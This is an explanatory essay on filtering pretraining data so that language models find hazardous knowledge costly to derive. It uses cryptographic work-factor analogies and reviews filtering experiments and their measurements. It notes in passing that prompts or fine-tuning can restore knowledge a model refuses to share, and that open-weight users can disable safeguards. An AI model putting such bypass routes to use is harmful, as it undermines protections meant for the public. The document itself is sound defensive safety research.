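# Filtering AI training data to make hazardous knowledge costly to derive

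## What it means to raise the cost of a derivation instead of preventing it

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected documents, or selected words within documents, from the text on which a developer first trains a language model. Developers filter so that the model will lack knowledge of some hazardous subject, such as the parts of biology that bear on weapons or the techniques for breaking into computer systems. A model cannot repeat what it never learned, but if it reasons well and has a broad grounding in general science, it may work out the missing material anyway. In that case, the filter has only made the material harder to derive. Whether filtering is worth the trouble depends on how much harder the derivation becomes, and for whom.

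### Where a model's knowledge comes from, and what a filter takes away

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The program feeds the model a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI. The model learns facts this way without anyone entering them by hand. For example, it can complete "The capital of France is" because weights that encode the fact predict many sentences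 better than weights that don't.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of data. A hospital might want a general model fine-tuned on X-ray images, for instance. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge it refuses to share stays in its weights, and a clever prompt or a little more fine-tuning can bring it out again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. This is why researchers are interested in filtering the text before pretraining starts.

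In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out biology that serves as a harmless proxy for weapons-related knowledge. A program searched every training document for several thousand terms typical of that biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. A classifier, a small separate model trained on labelled examples to tell the unwanted documents from ordinary biology, checked the rest and discarded those that scored above a threshold. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training itself needed. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about one pretraining document in twelve. They then trained models from scratch on what was left.

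This kind of filter removes some harmless papers that happen to use two of the listed terms and misses some unwanted ones that avoid them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents, partly because unwanted tokens often appear in documents that are otherwise fine. But even a filter that made no mistakes would remove only text, and a model might still be able to derive the knowledge if the remaining text implies it.

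### Recalling, looking up and deriving

A model can produce an answer in three ways. It can recall the answer from its training text, look it up in a document that the user has pasted into the prompt or a search tool has fetched, or derive it by reasoning from other things it knows. Filtering acts directly on recall. It doesn't prevent look-up, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the removed knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. The effect of filtering on derivation is much harder to determine.

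*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives a harmless example of a text that implies a fact it leaves out. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between well-known cities and a place they called "City 50337". One statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney. None named the city, and the researchers left out every known city within 2,000 km of it. Together, though, the distances are enough to identify it. The distance from Sydney places City 50337 on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points. A third distance shows which point is correct, and it is Paris. When the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, what country it was in and what people ate there, it did consistently better than random guessing among the hidden cities.

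The model made the inference during training, so it didn't have to work through the circles when a user asked and could answer as easily as if the text had stated the fact. If pretraining on filtered text did the same for a hazardous fact, the filter would not have made that fact any harder to obtain. Whether this happens with realistic filters is unknown, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem. In the 2024 experiments the effect was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated facts, but those models are now several generations old.

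The other kind of derivation happens when somebody uses the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and inference compute is the amount of computation used to answer a prompt. Reasoning models use a lot of it because, before answering, they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, where they can propose, test and drop ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then justified that answer line by line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and came to favour the coffee beans.

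Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that users can choose which tasks get more inference compute. Scaling up pretraining tenfold makes a model more expensive to run on every task, whereas a user can use a thousand times more inference compute on one hard mathematics problem and no more on easy questions. Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute would, though the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. This helps someone who wants a single missing piece of knowledge, but once the gains level off, more compute may not help a model that is stuck.

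Computation is also only part of the derivation cost. Each attempt by a model produces a candidate answer that may be wrong, so somebody has to check it. Checking that City 50337 is Paris takes a minute with an atlas, while checking a derived dose for a new medicine takes a clinical trial. The derivation cost is the expected total of inference, checking, time and expertise needed before an attempt succeeds and somebody knows that it has.

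### Two aims for a filter

A developer who filters training data may have a strong aim or a weak one. The strong aim is that nobody can reach the removed knowledge through the model, however long they try. The weak aim is that people can reach it only at a cost many of them will not accept. If *C* is the derivation cost and *B* is the most that a particular person is able and willing to spend, the strong aim requires *C* to exceed every possible *B*. The weak aim requires only that *C* exceed *B* for most of the people the developer is worried about, and that those people have no less costly way to get the same knowledge. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers by a standard similar to the weak aim.

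When they are being careful, people who filter training data tend to say they aim to make derivation harder, not impossible. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language article about the 2025 paper it led, gives the goal as "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on an arbitrary amount of good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little. Casper and colleagues write of safeguards in general that the most one can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Both remarks concern fine-tuning, but much the same reasoning applies to derivation.

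In a more recent commercial example, Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, and it still beat its predecessor. The measures lowered the model's hacking ability but did not prevent it. Moonshot's stated purpose was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a modest goal that a model with considerable hacking ability can meet.

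The two aims are easy to confuse, though. Writing on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026), the lead author of the 2025 paper, worried that companies do so by treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks a robust solution would keep an open-weight model from learning the target knowledge and from reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. Aggressive filtering "may work for a time", he wrote, but won't keep working as models improve. He also regretted that his own paper had been too optimistic.

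### The argument that a capable model can reconstruct what the filter removed

When the 2025 paper came out, a reader on the same forum put to O'Brien an objection that bears directly on the strong aim. Together with related remarks by other participants, it comes to this:

1. People once worked this knowledge out, having started without it.
2. The general science they started from stays in the training data, because a model without it would be of little use.
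3. The skills that lead from the general science to the removed knowledge are the same skills that make the model useful, so the developer can't take those away either.
4. Therefore a sufficiently capable model can reconstruct the removed knowledge, filter or no filter.

The first premise is true, but it shows only that the knowledge can be derived, not that anyone can derive it by reasoning alone. The people who first derived it had laboratories. Much technical knowledge consists of measured values, or of tricks that somebody found after many failed experiments, and reasoning can't produce a number that only measurement can supply. A model working with a person who can run experiments might derive the knowledge, but those experiments then add to the difficulty of the derivation.

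The second premise is harder to resist. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately kept general biology in their training data. The objector added that ordinary text may also contain "shadows" of what the filter removed, such as an engineering principle in one place, a reported experiment in another and a passing mention in a novel or news story. City 50337 is an example of this. A developer could also filter out neighbouring science, but the objector thought that making a model safe this way would require removing all of physics and chemistry, or else crippling the model's reasoning. Either would defeat the purpose of building it.

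The objection depends mostly on its third premise. If breaking a problem into steps and testing candidates against known principles is one general skill, a developer can't separate its hazardous uses from its harmless ones. In 2025 the objector conceded that filtering might still work, because reconstructing missing knowledge is akin to innovation, which language models had been bad at and perhaps always would be. That possibility looks much less reassuring now. O'Brien admits that in the summer of 2025 he tentatively argued, judging by the chatbots of the day, that models gave attackers little they couldn't find by searching for themselves. By the autumn of 2026 he had a fleet of Claude models automating his experiments around the clock. Another reader had argued early on that if a developer can so easily keep a model from dangerous knowledge, the model isn't very smart.

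So the argument is probably right about the strong aim, at least for knowledge that doesn't depend on a measurement that can't be recovered. But its conclusion is only that a derivation is possible, and it doesn't include an estimate of the effort required. The weak aim depends on that effort, and the conclusion would be the same whether the derivation took one prompt or ten thousand attempts and a specialist to sort through them.

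One participant in the same forum discussions accepted that models could in principle re-derive existing technologies, since humans did it once, but replied that inventing something through a chain of thought may be disproportionately hard when the whole pattern is missing from what the model learned to produce. Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method for finding the shortest route through a network, illustrates the idea. Its central step is to settle the nearest unvisited point, update the distances to its neighbours, and repeat. A model that has seen this step many times produces it as soon as a shortest-route problem comes up. A model that has never seen it may have learned all about networks and distances and still have to work out the step in words, while the rest of its training favours other methods. If models do work this way, a filter that removed every trace of a pattern could make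 derivation far harder than the small amount of missing text would suggest.

The participant offered the reply as a guess, and the objectors didn't estimate how much work a reconstruction would take. The closest thing to a test is *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which suppressed 20 classic algorithms, including Dijkstra's, in three small models. Nine of the algorithms were never recovered by any of the models without hints.

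### Whose computer the model runs on

The weak aim means different things depending on who controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The company behind a served model keeps the weights, and users send prompts and receive answers.

A company that serves a model can see every attempt to derive hazardous knowledge, and it can screen prompts and outputs, close accounts, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Filtering can make misuse easier for the company to detect, apart from any computation it adds. An unfiltered model can give a user the answer to a single question, which may slip past the screening, whereas a user of a filtered model may need hundreds of attempts at the same problem, which are much easier to spot. The company can also restore the knowledge selectively. EleutherAI suggests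 that providers could connect a filtered model to a database of the removed material for trusted users only.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, Casper and colleagues explain, users can switch off any safeguard outside the model, nobody can monitor what they do, and there is no reliable way to recall the copies. Users can also fine-tune the model and make as many attempts as their hardware allows. The filter can then protect only by making the hazardous knowledge harder to derive, and the developer has to build in any protection before release because users can refuse later patches.

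Running the model adds to the cost of a derivation. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest open models take substantial compute and technical expertise to run and fine-tune, and conclude that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is only partly reassuring, because a high derivation cost deters those actors least. Ord makes the related point that the more a model's performance depends on compute at the time of use, the less its free weights are worth to somebody who wants to run it at scale, since that person still has to pay for the inference. Somebody who needs only a few answers doesn't have to pay for inference at scale, and can make up for a weaker model by spending more on each answer.

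## Protection measured by cost in cryptography and security

Security engineers estimate the cost of defeating a protection, called the work factor, and compare it with the resources of likely attackers. Designers of computer systems were already applying this principle in 1975. Engineers rarely expect a protection to hold against everyone forever. A four-letter password, for example, has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one every ten seconds would need about 53 days of nonstop work to try them all, which may be enough protection against a casual attacker. A computer trying a million a second would finish in under half a second, so the same password gives far less protection against an attacker with a computer.

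Those designers also warned that the effort needed to break a protection often can't be calculated. An engineer can count the steps needed to try every password. But many other protections have no systematic attack, so an intruder has to wait for hardware to fail or look for a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably say how long that will take. A filtered model falls between these cases. A user can run it on the same problem repeatedly, much as an attacker tries passwords, and the expected effort then depends on how often an attempt succeeds. But nobody has a list of all possible ideas to try, and the success rate could jump as soon as somebody finds a better way to ask the question.

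### Secrecy against unlimited computing, and secrecy that rests on work

Cryptographers distinguish theoretical from practical secrecy, following Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which grew out of a confidential report of 1946. Theoretical secrecy is how safe a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and practical secrecy is how much labour the enemy needs to break it. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the enemy learns nothing about the original message by intercepting the enciphered one. The one-time pad achieves this by combining the message with a random key of the same length. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) gives a smaller example. If an English word becomes XMD when each letter is swapped for another, the word could be "now", "and" or "the". A faster computer can't determine which, because XMD doesn't contain that information.

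A measured value has the same protection if a filter removes every report of it and the remaining text doesn't imply it. This protection lasts only until somebody repeats the measurement.

Most ciphers lack perfect secrecy. Once the enemy has intercepted enough text, only one key fits, and the cipher is safe only if finding that key takes too much work. Shannon measured this work by the work characteristic *W*(*N*), the average number of man-hours needed to find the key from *N* letters of intercepted text. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and roughly 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to leave one solution. A machine that tested a key every microsecond would need trillions of years to try them all.

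People solve simple substitution ciphers for amusement by guessing one letter at a time and checking each guess against the frequency of letters in English, rather than testing whole keys. Shannon calculated that 88 tests would find the key if each ruled out half the remaining keys. He considered vulnerability to this kind of testing the crucial weakness of most ciphers, and deriving hazardous knowledge may well have the same weakness. Somebody who can check each intermediate step of a model's reasoning needs far fewer attempts than somebody who learns only whether the final answer works.

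The mathematician John Nash described the same idea of practical secrecy in letters reproduced in LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation*. He observed that a short stretch of enciphered message already more or less determines the key, but that the cipher could still be secure in practice if computing the key took long enough.

Public-key cryptography takes this further, since the user publishes the information that determines the secret. Diffie and Hellman proposed the idea, and in 1978 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, gave a working version. With toy numbers it goes like this:

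1. Alice picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3.
2. Bob wants to send her the number 4. He raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. Alice raises 31 to the power 7, which is her private key, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.

An eavesdropper who finds the factors of 33 can work out the private key, 7, which is the number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each. With primes that large, the public key still completely determines the private key, and a procedure for finding it still exists, but with the methods they knew it would have taken an amount of computation that Diffie and Hellman call "finite but impossibly large".

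Alice can also keep ahead of faster computers by publishing a longer number. If she doubles its number of digits, encryption takes at most about eight times as long, while an eavesdropper who looks for the factors by trying one divisor after another has up to 10²⁰⁰ candidates to check instead of up to 10¹⁰⁰. Mathematicians have since found much faster methods of breaking the system, but on ordinary computers the work required by the best known attacks still grows far faster than Alice's own.

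### Short descriptions that take a long time to compute

The general science left in a filtered model's training data is like a public key, and the removed fact is like the private key. Computer scientists can state the relation between them exactly using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a piece of data. The conditional version, *K*(*y* | *x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when it can also read *x*. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) describes a time-bounded version, *K*ᵗ, which counts only programs that finish within *t* steps.

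Let *x* be the remaining science and *y* the removed fact, and let *K*(*y* | *x*) be the length of the shortest program that computes *y* from *x*. If *K*(*y* | *x*) is large, the fact contains information that the science lacks, as a measured value does. If it is small, the fact follows from the science, but filtering can still protect it if *K*ᵗ(*y* | *x*), which counts only programs that finish within time *t*, is large for every *t* that is feasible for a person.

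In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett gives the example of the second million digits of pi. They look random, and the obvious quick way to print them is with a program that contains all million digits. A much shorter program can compute pi, discard the first million digits and print the next million, but it takes longer to run. If no short program is fast, the digits have what Bennett calls logical depth, meaning that producing them from a near-shortest description takes a lot of computation. A modern computer does this calculation in seconds, so even if the digits are deep, which nobody has proved, their depth would offer no protection.

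In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than *d* steps could be compressed by at least *s* bits. He also calls *y* deep relative to *x* if all the near-shortest programs that compute *y* from *x* are slow. A filter that made a hazardous fact take a lot of computation to derive would leave it deep relative to the knowledge remaining in the model.

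Cryptography uses the same gap between storing and computing in proofs of space, in which a computer proves that it has set aside storage for someone else. The constructions in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) rely on a function whose output a computer can compute from the input in a long time *T*. No short description is enough to reproduce the output from the input in much less time than *T*, so a computer that has to answer quickly must have stored the output. An unfiltered model resembles the computer that stored the output, whereas a filtered model has to take the time to derive it.

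Some of Bennett's other results are less encouraging for filtering. Suppose someone compares a deep string of bits with an equally long string of coin tosses, writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The result also looks like coin tosses. Neither random-looking string alone shows any trace of the deep string, yet anyone who has both can recover it almost at once. Scientific literature isn't built this way, but two documents that a filter judges harmless individually may similarly contain a removed fact between them.

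Bennett also calls an object "wise" if it is deep and many other deep objects are easy to compute from it. A trained model might be a modest example, since training puts an enormous amount of computation into its weights. Deriving a removed fact could then take a lot of computation from textbooks alone, but much less from a model already trained on them.

### Password hashing with an adjustable cost

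Password storage is a clear case of engineers deliberately choosing how much work an attack takes. If a system stores passwords in readable form, anyone who copies the file has them all. Systems therefore store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse except by guessing. When a user logs in, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief with a copy of the file can do the same with every word in a dictionary.

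In *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*, Provos and Mazières (1999) argue that hashing a password must take more computation over time, because computers get faster while the passwords people choose get no longer or more random. Unix's original hash function, crypt, ran about 3.6 times a second on a 1977 machine, and the computation it required was fixed. Provos and Mazières estimated that a purpose-built machine of the late 1990s could try every possible password in 22 days, compared with 875 years for the fastest general-purpose processor they had.

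Provos and Mazières's replacement, bcrypt, has a cost setting that controls how many times the function repeats a slow preparatory step. Raising the setting by one doubles the number of repetitions. The function also uses a salt, a random value that the system stores with each password, so thieves can't hash the dictionary once and use the results on everybody. Provos and Mazières argue that if users will wait one second to log in, the function can take at most a second, and making it much quicker would weaken it without any benefit to users.

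Let *R* be the share of users who choose the most common password, *c* the computing time one guess takes and *W* the computing time available to the thief. The thief can make *W*/*c* guesses, each with a chance of at most *R* of being right, so the chance of finding a given user's password is at most *R* × *W*/*c*. If *R* is 1 in 10,000, a guess takes one second and the thief has 1,000 seconds, the chance is at most 10%. If computers become ten times faster, this limit rises to 100% unless the operator makes each guess require ten times as much computation, which keeps it at 10%.

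Attackers can guess passwords through the login system, where the operator can notice them and slow them down, or they can steal the file of password hashes and guess in private, where only the computation each guess requires slows them down. A company that serves a filtered model can similarly notice and slow down users who try to derive hazardous knowledge from it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can work on the model in private, like an attacker with the stolen file.

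### The Nth Country Experiment

There is little evidence on how much effort people need to derive withheld knowledge, but Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, tested this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever unspecified country would next acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon using only the open literature and some help with computing. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it lasted until the spring of 1967 and took about three person-years.

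The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could arrive at a credible design. Fulton's State Department *Briefing on Nth Country Study* described it as a success for three young physicists working part-time. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is not convinced. Censors removed the passages that would show whether the design was sound, and in the surviving fragments of the laboratory's critique, the reviewers call the physicists' confidence in one of their main predictions unwarranted. Dobson recalled decades later that a senior colleague had told the physicists informally that the design would have worked. Wellerstein adds that a design on paper is still very far from a weapon.

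So "three person-years" is the effort spent on an answer that outsiders still can't grade, and the people who spent it were unusually able. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, who edited the report, suggested not, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a solution existed, which the scientists of the 1940s hadn't known, and had two decades of newer publications to read. A person trying to get a removed fact out of a filtered model also knows that there is something to find.

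The laboratory had its supervising committee communicate with the physicists only in writing, in case a surprised expression told them that they were on the right track. That precaution suggests how much a little feedback can help, and a user with some expertise can give a model this kind of feedback all the time. The checking was also unusually good, because Livermore's staff could compare the result with their own calculations, using computer codes that the physicists didn't have. Anyone working outside such a laboratory would have had to find another way to check, and the three person-years don't include that work.

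### Where filtering is weaker than a cipher

Shannon wrote that a cipher designer has to maximise the minimum amount of work the enemy must do. Resisting the standard attacks isn't enough, because designers had often built systems to resist every known method, only for somebody to invent a new one. He suggested, as one remedy, designing the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious. Rivest and colleagues did roughly this with factoring.

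Even in cryptography, the lower bound on an attacker's work is an assumption. Cryptography of this kind needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that they exist. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved that they exist exactly when *K*ᵗ, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit, is "mildly hard" to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for at least a small share of strings. So if this kind of cryptography is possible, no efficient method can reliably compute *K*ᵗ. The theorem is about randomly chosen strings, not facts in medicine, but it gives little hope that a developer could calculate how hard it would be to derive a removed fact from the remaining text.

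Cryptographers at least have one precisely defined problem that many able people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. A developer who filters a subject is dealing with thousands of separate facts, each with its own unknown shortest derivation, and has no reason to think that deriving any of them is as hard as factoring. The available evidence consists of failures by particular models. Zhao and colleagues' small models never recovered some algorithms without hints, but this does not establish a minimum amount of work for a better model.

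Filtering also has no equivalent of bcrypt's cost setting. Before training, a developer can filter more aggressively, but nobody knows how to convert "remove another 2% of the documents" into "make the derivation take ten times as much work". After release, the developer of an open-weight model can't change the amount of work at all. Password systems share some of this problem, because raising the cost setting doesn't protect hashes that have already been stolen. But the operator can make the stolen hashes useless by telling users to change their passwords, whereas a developer can't change the biological facts that filtering was meant to withhold.

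When computers get faster, Alice can use a longer key with little extra computation and end up further ahead of the eavesdropper. Filtering doesn't benefit from progress in this way. It is more like a password of fixed length, which becomes easier to guess as computers improve. The gap in the model's knowledge stays the same after release, while inference gets cheaper and users can move to models that reason better. Legitimate users want these improvements, so developers have good reason to keep making them.

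Shannon thought a cipher did its job if it delayed the enemy until the information was obsolete. Orders for a ship's movements may be worthless in a week, but a method for making something dangerous generally stays dangerous for decades. A cipher also limits the damage from a single failure, because an eavesdropper who finds Alice's private key still can't read Bob's mail. But if one person derives the filtered knowledge and posts it online, filtering no longer protects against anyone who reads the post.

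## What filtering takes out of a model and how the effect is measured

Researchers measure a filter's effect by training models with and without it, then comparing how well they handle the filtered subject (the forget domain) and the subjects that should be preserved (the retain domain). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, is the most thorough comparison so far. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have hazardous abilities worth measuring, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep biology intact.

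### Building the filter

They first defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments and human physiology, and to exclude psychology, public health and childcare. This definition mostly follows the topics of the medical exam questions they later used as tests. That probably makes the filter look a little more effective than it would be in practice, because a developer worried about misuse can't know in advance which questions people will ask.

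Next they needed text with the medical tokens labelled. They ran sample documents through Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. About 600 of the features related to medicine. They labelled a token "medical" if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This way, the whole phrase "insert the catheter" is labelled, not just "catheter".

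This procedure takes far too much compute to run on an entire pretraining corpus, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to predict the labels. The classifier estimates the probability that each token is medical. It uses the text on both sides of the token, since the words around "virus" show whether the passage is about medicine or computer security.

The threshold is the probability above which the filter flags a token. Suppose a text contains 120 medical tokens and the filter flags 100 tokens, 90 of which are medical. Its precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, is 90%. Its recall, the share of medical tokens that it flags, is 75%. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Rathi and Radford picked the threshold with the highest F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low (0.82 in this example).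 Their classifier scored 0.89 on web pages. They also tried lower thresholds, which removed more medical knowledge for a given loss of other abilities once the models were large enough. At any one model size, though, lower thresholds made the models worse in general.

Once the classifier has scored the corpus, the developer can remove whole documents or single tokens. Removing whole documents is imprecise. Only about 23% of the documents in the corpus, a collection of educational web pages, contained no medical tokens. The document filter discarded 18% of the documents, and about half of the tokens in those weren't medical. It also left scattered medical phrases in the documents it kept, and a model can learn from such phrases. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in otherwise English text.

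Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but ignores the loss on them. In "the nurse gave him ibuprofen and went home", the model sees "ibuprofen" when it predicts "and went home", but training never corrects its guess at "ibuprofen" itself. Token removal also ignores the loss on "ibuprofen", and it replaces the word with a placeholder. The sentence then makes less sense, but the model can't learn about the drug from seeing the word in context.

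A filter also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began masking only after 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective.

### What the filtered models lost

Researchers trained series of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on unfiltered text and on versions filtered by token or by document. On medical articles, the largest model trained with token removal had a compute slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with less than 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of around 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Token filtering also reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in performance on medicine.

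Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. When the researchers asked common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies, the models with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one replied that Covid is typically associated with temperatures below 0°C.

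Scores near chance are hard to interpret. A model may fail a multiple-choice test because it has rarely seen the format, although O'Brien and colleagues checked this for their own filtered models and concluded that they most likely lacked the knowledge. The larger problem is that two models can both score near chance even though one is much closer to having the skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training data for single skills and later restored it. Among models that started near the bottom of the scale, the score correctly predicted which of two would need less data to learn the skill in only 53% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A measure based on how far each model had progressed on the rest of its training text was right in 85% of pairs.

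### How the compute slowdown is calculated

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, *C*₁/*C*₂. *C*₁ is the pretraining compute the filtered model used, and *C*₂ is the compute at which an unfiltered model would have had the same loss on medical text. They estimated *C*₂ by plotting the losses of their unfiltered models against pretraining compute and connecting the points.

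Loss falls slowly as compute grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−α) for some small number α. If *r* is the filtered model's loss divided by the loss of an unfiltered model with the same compute, the slowdown is *r*^(1/α). Because α is small, a moderate difference in loss gives a large slowdown. With a hypothetical α of 0.1, a loss 1.4 times as high gives a slowdown of about 29, and a loss 2.4 times as high gives about 6,300.

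The figure of 7,000 also seems to lie outside the range of the data. A model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, takes about four times the compute, so the unfiltered models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, span a factor of about 900 in compute. To reach a 7,000th of the compute, the researchers would have had to extend the line below their smallest model. Token removal would still far outperform document filtering, but the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

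The slowdown grew with scale because α was smaller for the filtered models on medical text. These models still got better at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, since a large enough model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from examples in the prompt. They had no models close to that size to test this on.

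### Anthropic's test on hazardous questions

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a filter on a real target, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents to start with, so they had one of the company's Claude models write harmful and harmless ones and compared several classifiers on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94.

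A classifier's score on the synthetic documents was a poor guide to how well it would filter real data. When Chen and colleagues combined the small classifier with the one that had scored best, filtering slightly raised the model's accuracy on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. They ended up using the small classifier alone.

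Researchers pretrained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples, since the filtered model might otherwise have done worse because it trained on less text. They then tested the pairs on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on ordinary science, code or prose.

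Chen and colleagues call this a 33% relative reduction. Random guessing gets 25% on these questions, so they count only the part of each score above 25%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed a third of the model's lead over random guessing, but the filtered model gave only about 9% fewer right answers. If each model either knew an answer or guessed at random, the unfiltered one knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points, so the reduction in the lead could plausibly be anywhere from a little under 30% to almost 40%. The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the experiment had little room to show a large effect.

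### Why these figures are not derivation costs

A compute slowdown of 7,000 compares training runs. Users of the finished model don't repeat its training, so the figure doesn't mean they need 7,000 times as much compute to get an answer from the filtered model. The tests involved no long chain of thought and no repeated attempts at a problem, so they can't show how much of the missing medical knowledge a model could have worked out by reasoning.

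Loss is also an average over every token in a text, and it doesn't show whether a missing fact can be derived from the text that remains. If a filter removed a furniture shop's price lists, the model would predict those lists badly, and its compute slowdown on them would be large. If another page still mentioned that a lamp costs £24, a reasoning model could work out in one line that four lamps cost £96, at a derivation cost of a fraction of a penny. If no page gave the price of a lamp, no amount of reasoning would produce it, and the derivation cost would be infinite. The slowdown could be the same in both cases.

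Chess experiments by Marosi and Antal suggest how much a model can still learn from the text that filtering leaves. They trained models on games in which no player ever gives check, so the models never saw a reply to one. At the first check of a new game, these models' top-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games. But models not trained on replies to check also put a lot of probability on illegal moves. One that read such replies, but had the loss on them masked, put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, against 2% for an ordinary model. A test of legal play would have made much of the skill look missing, even though the model could already predict fairly well which legal reply a human would choose.

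Marosi and Antal also found that as their filtered models learned more from the rest of the text, they fell further behind unfiltered models on the withheld skill, much as the compute slowdown grew for medicine, but needed less data to acquire it. In the largest test, a 7-billion-parameter model had seen only 3% of the usual text about the programming language Rust. Once training resumed on unfiltered text, it closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach that level from scratch. These results measure how much more training a model needs, not how much more reasoning, but they are still a good reason not to treat a rising slowdown as rising protection.

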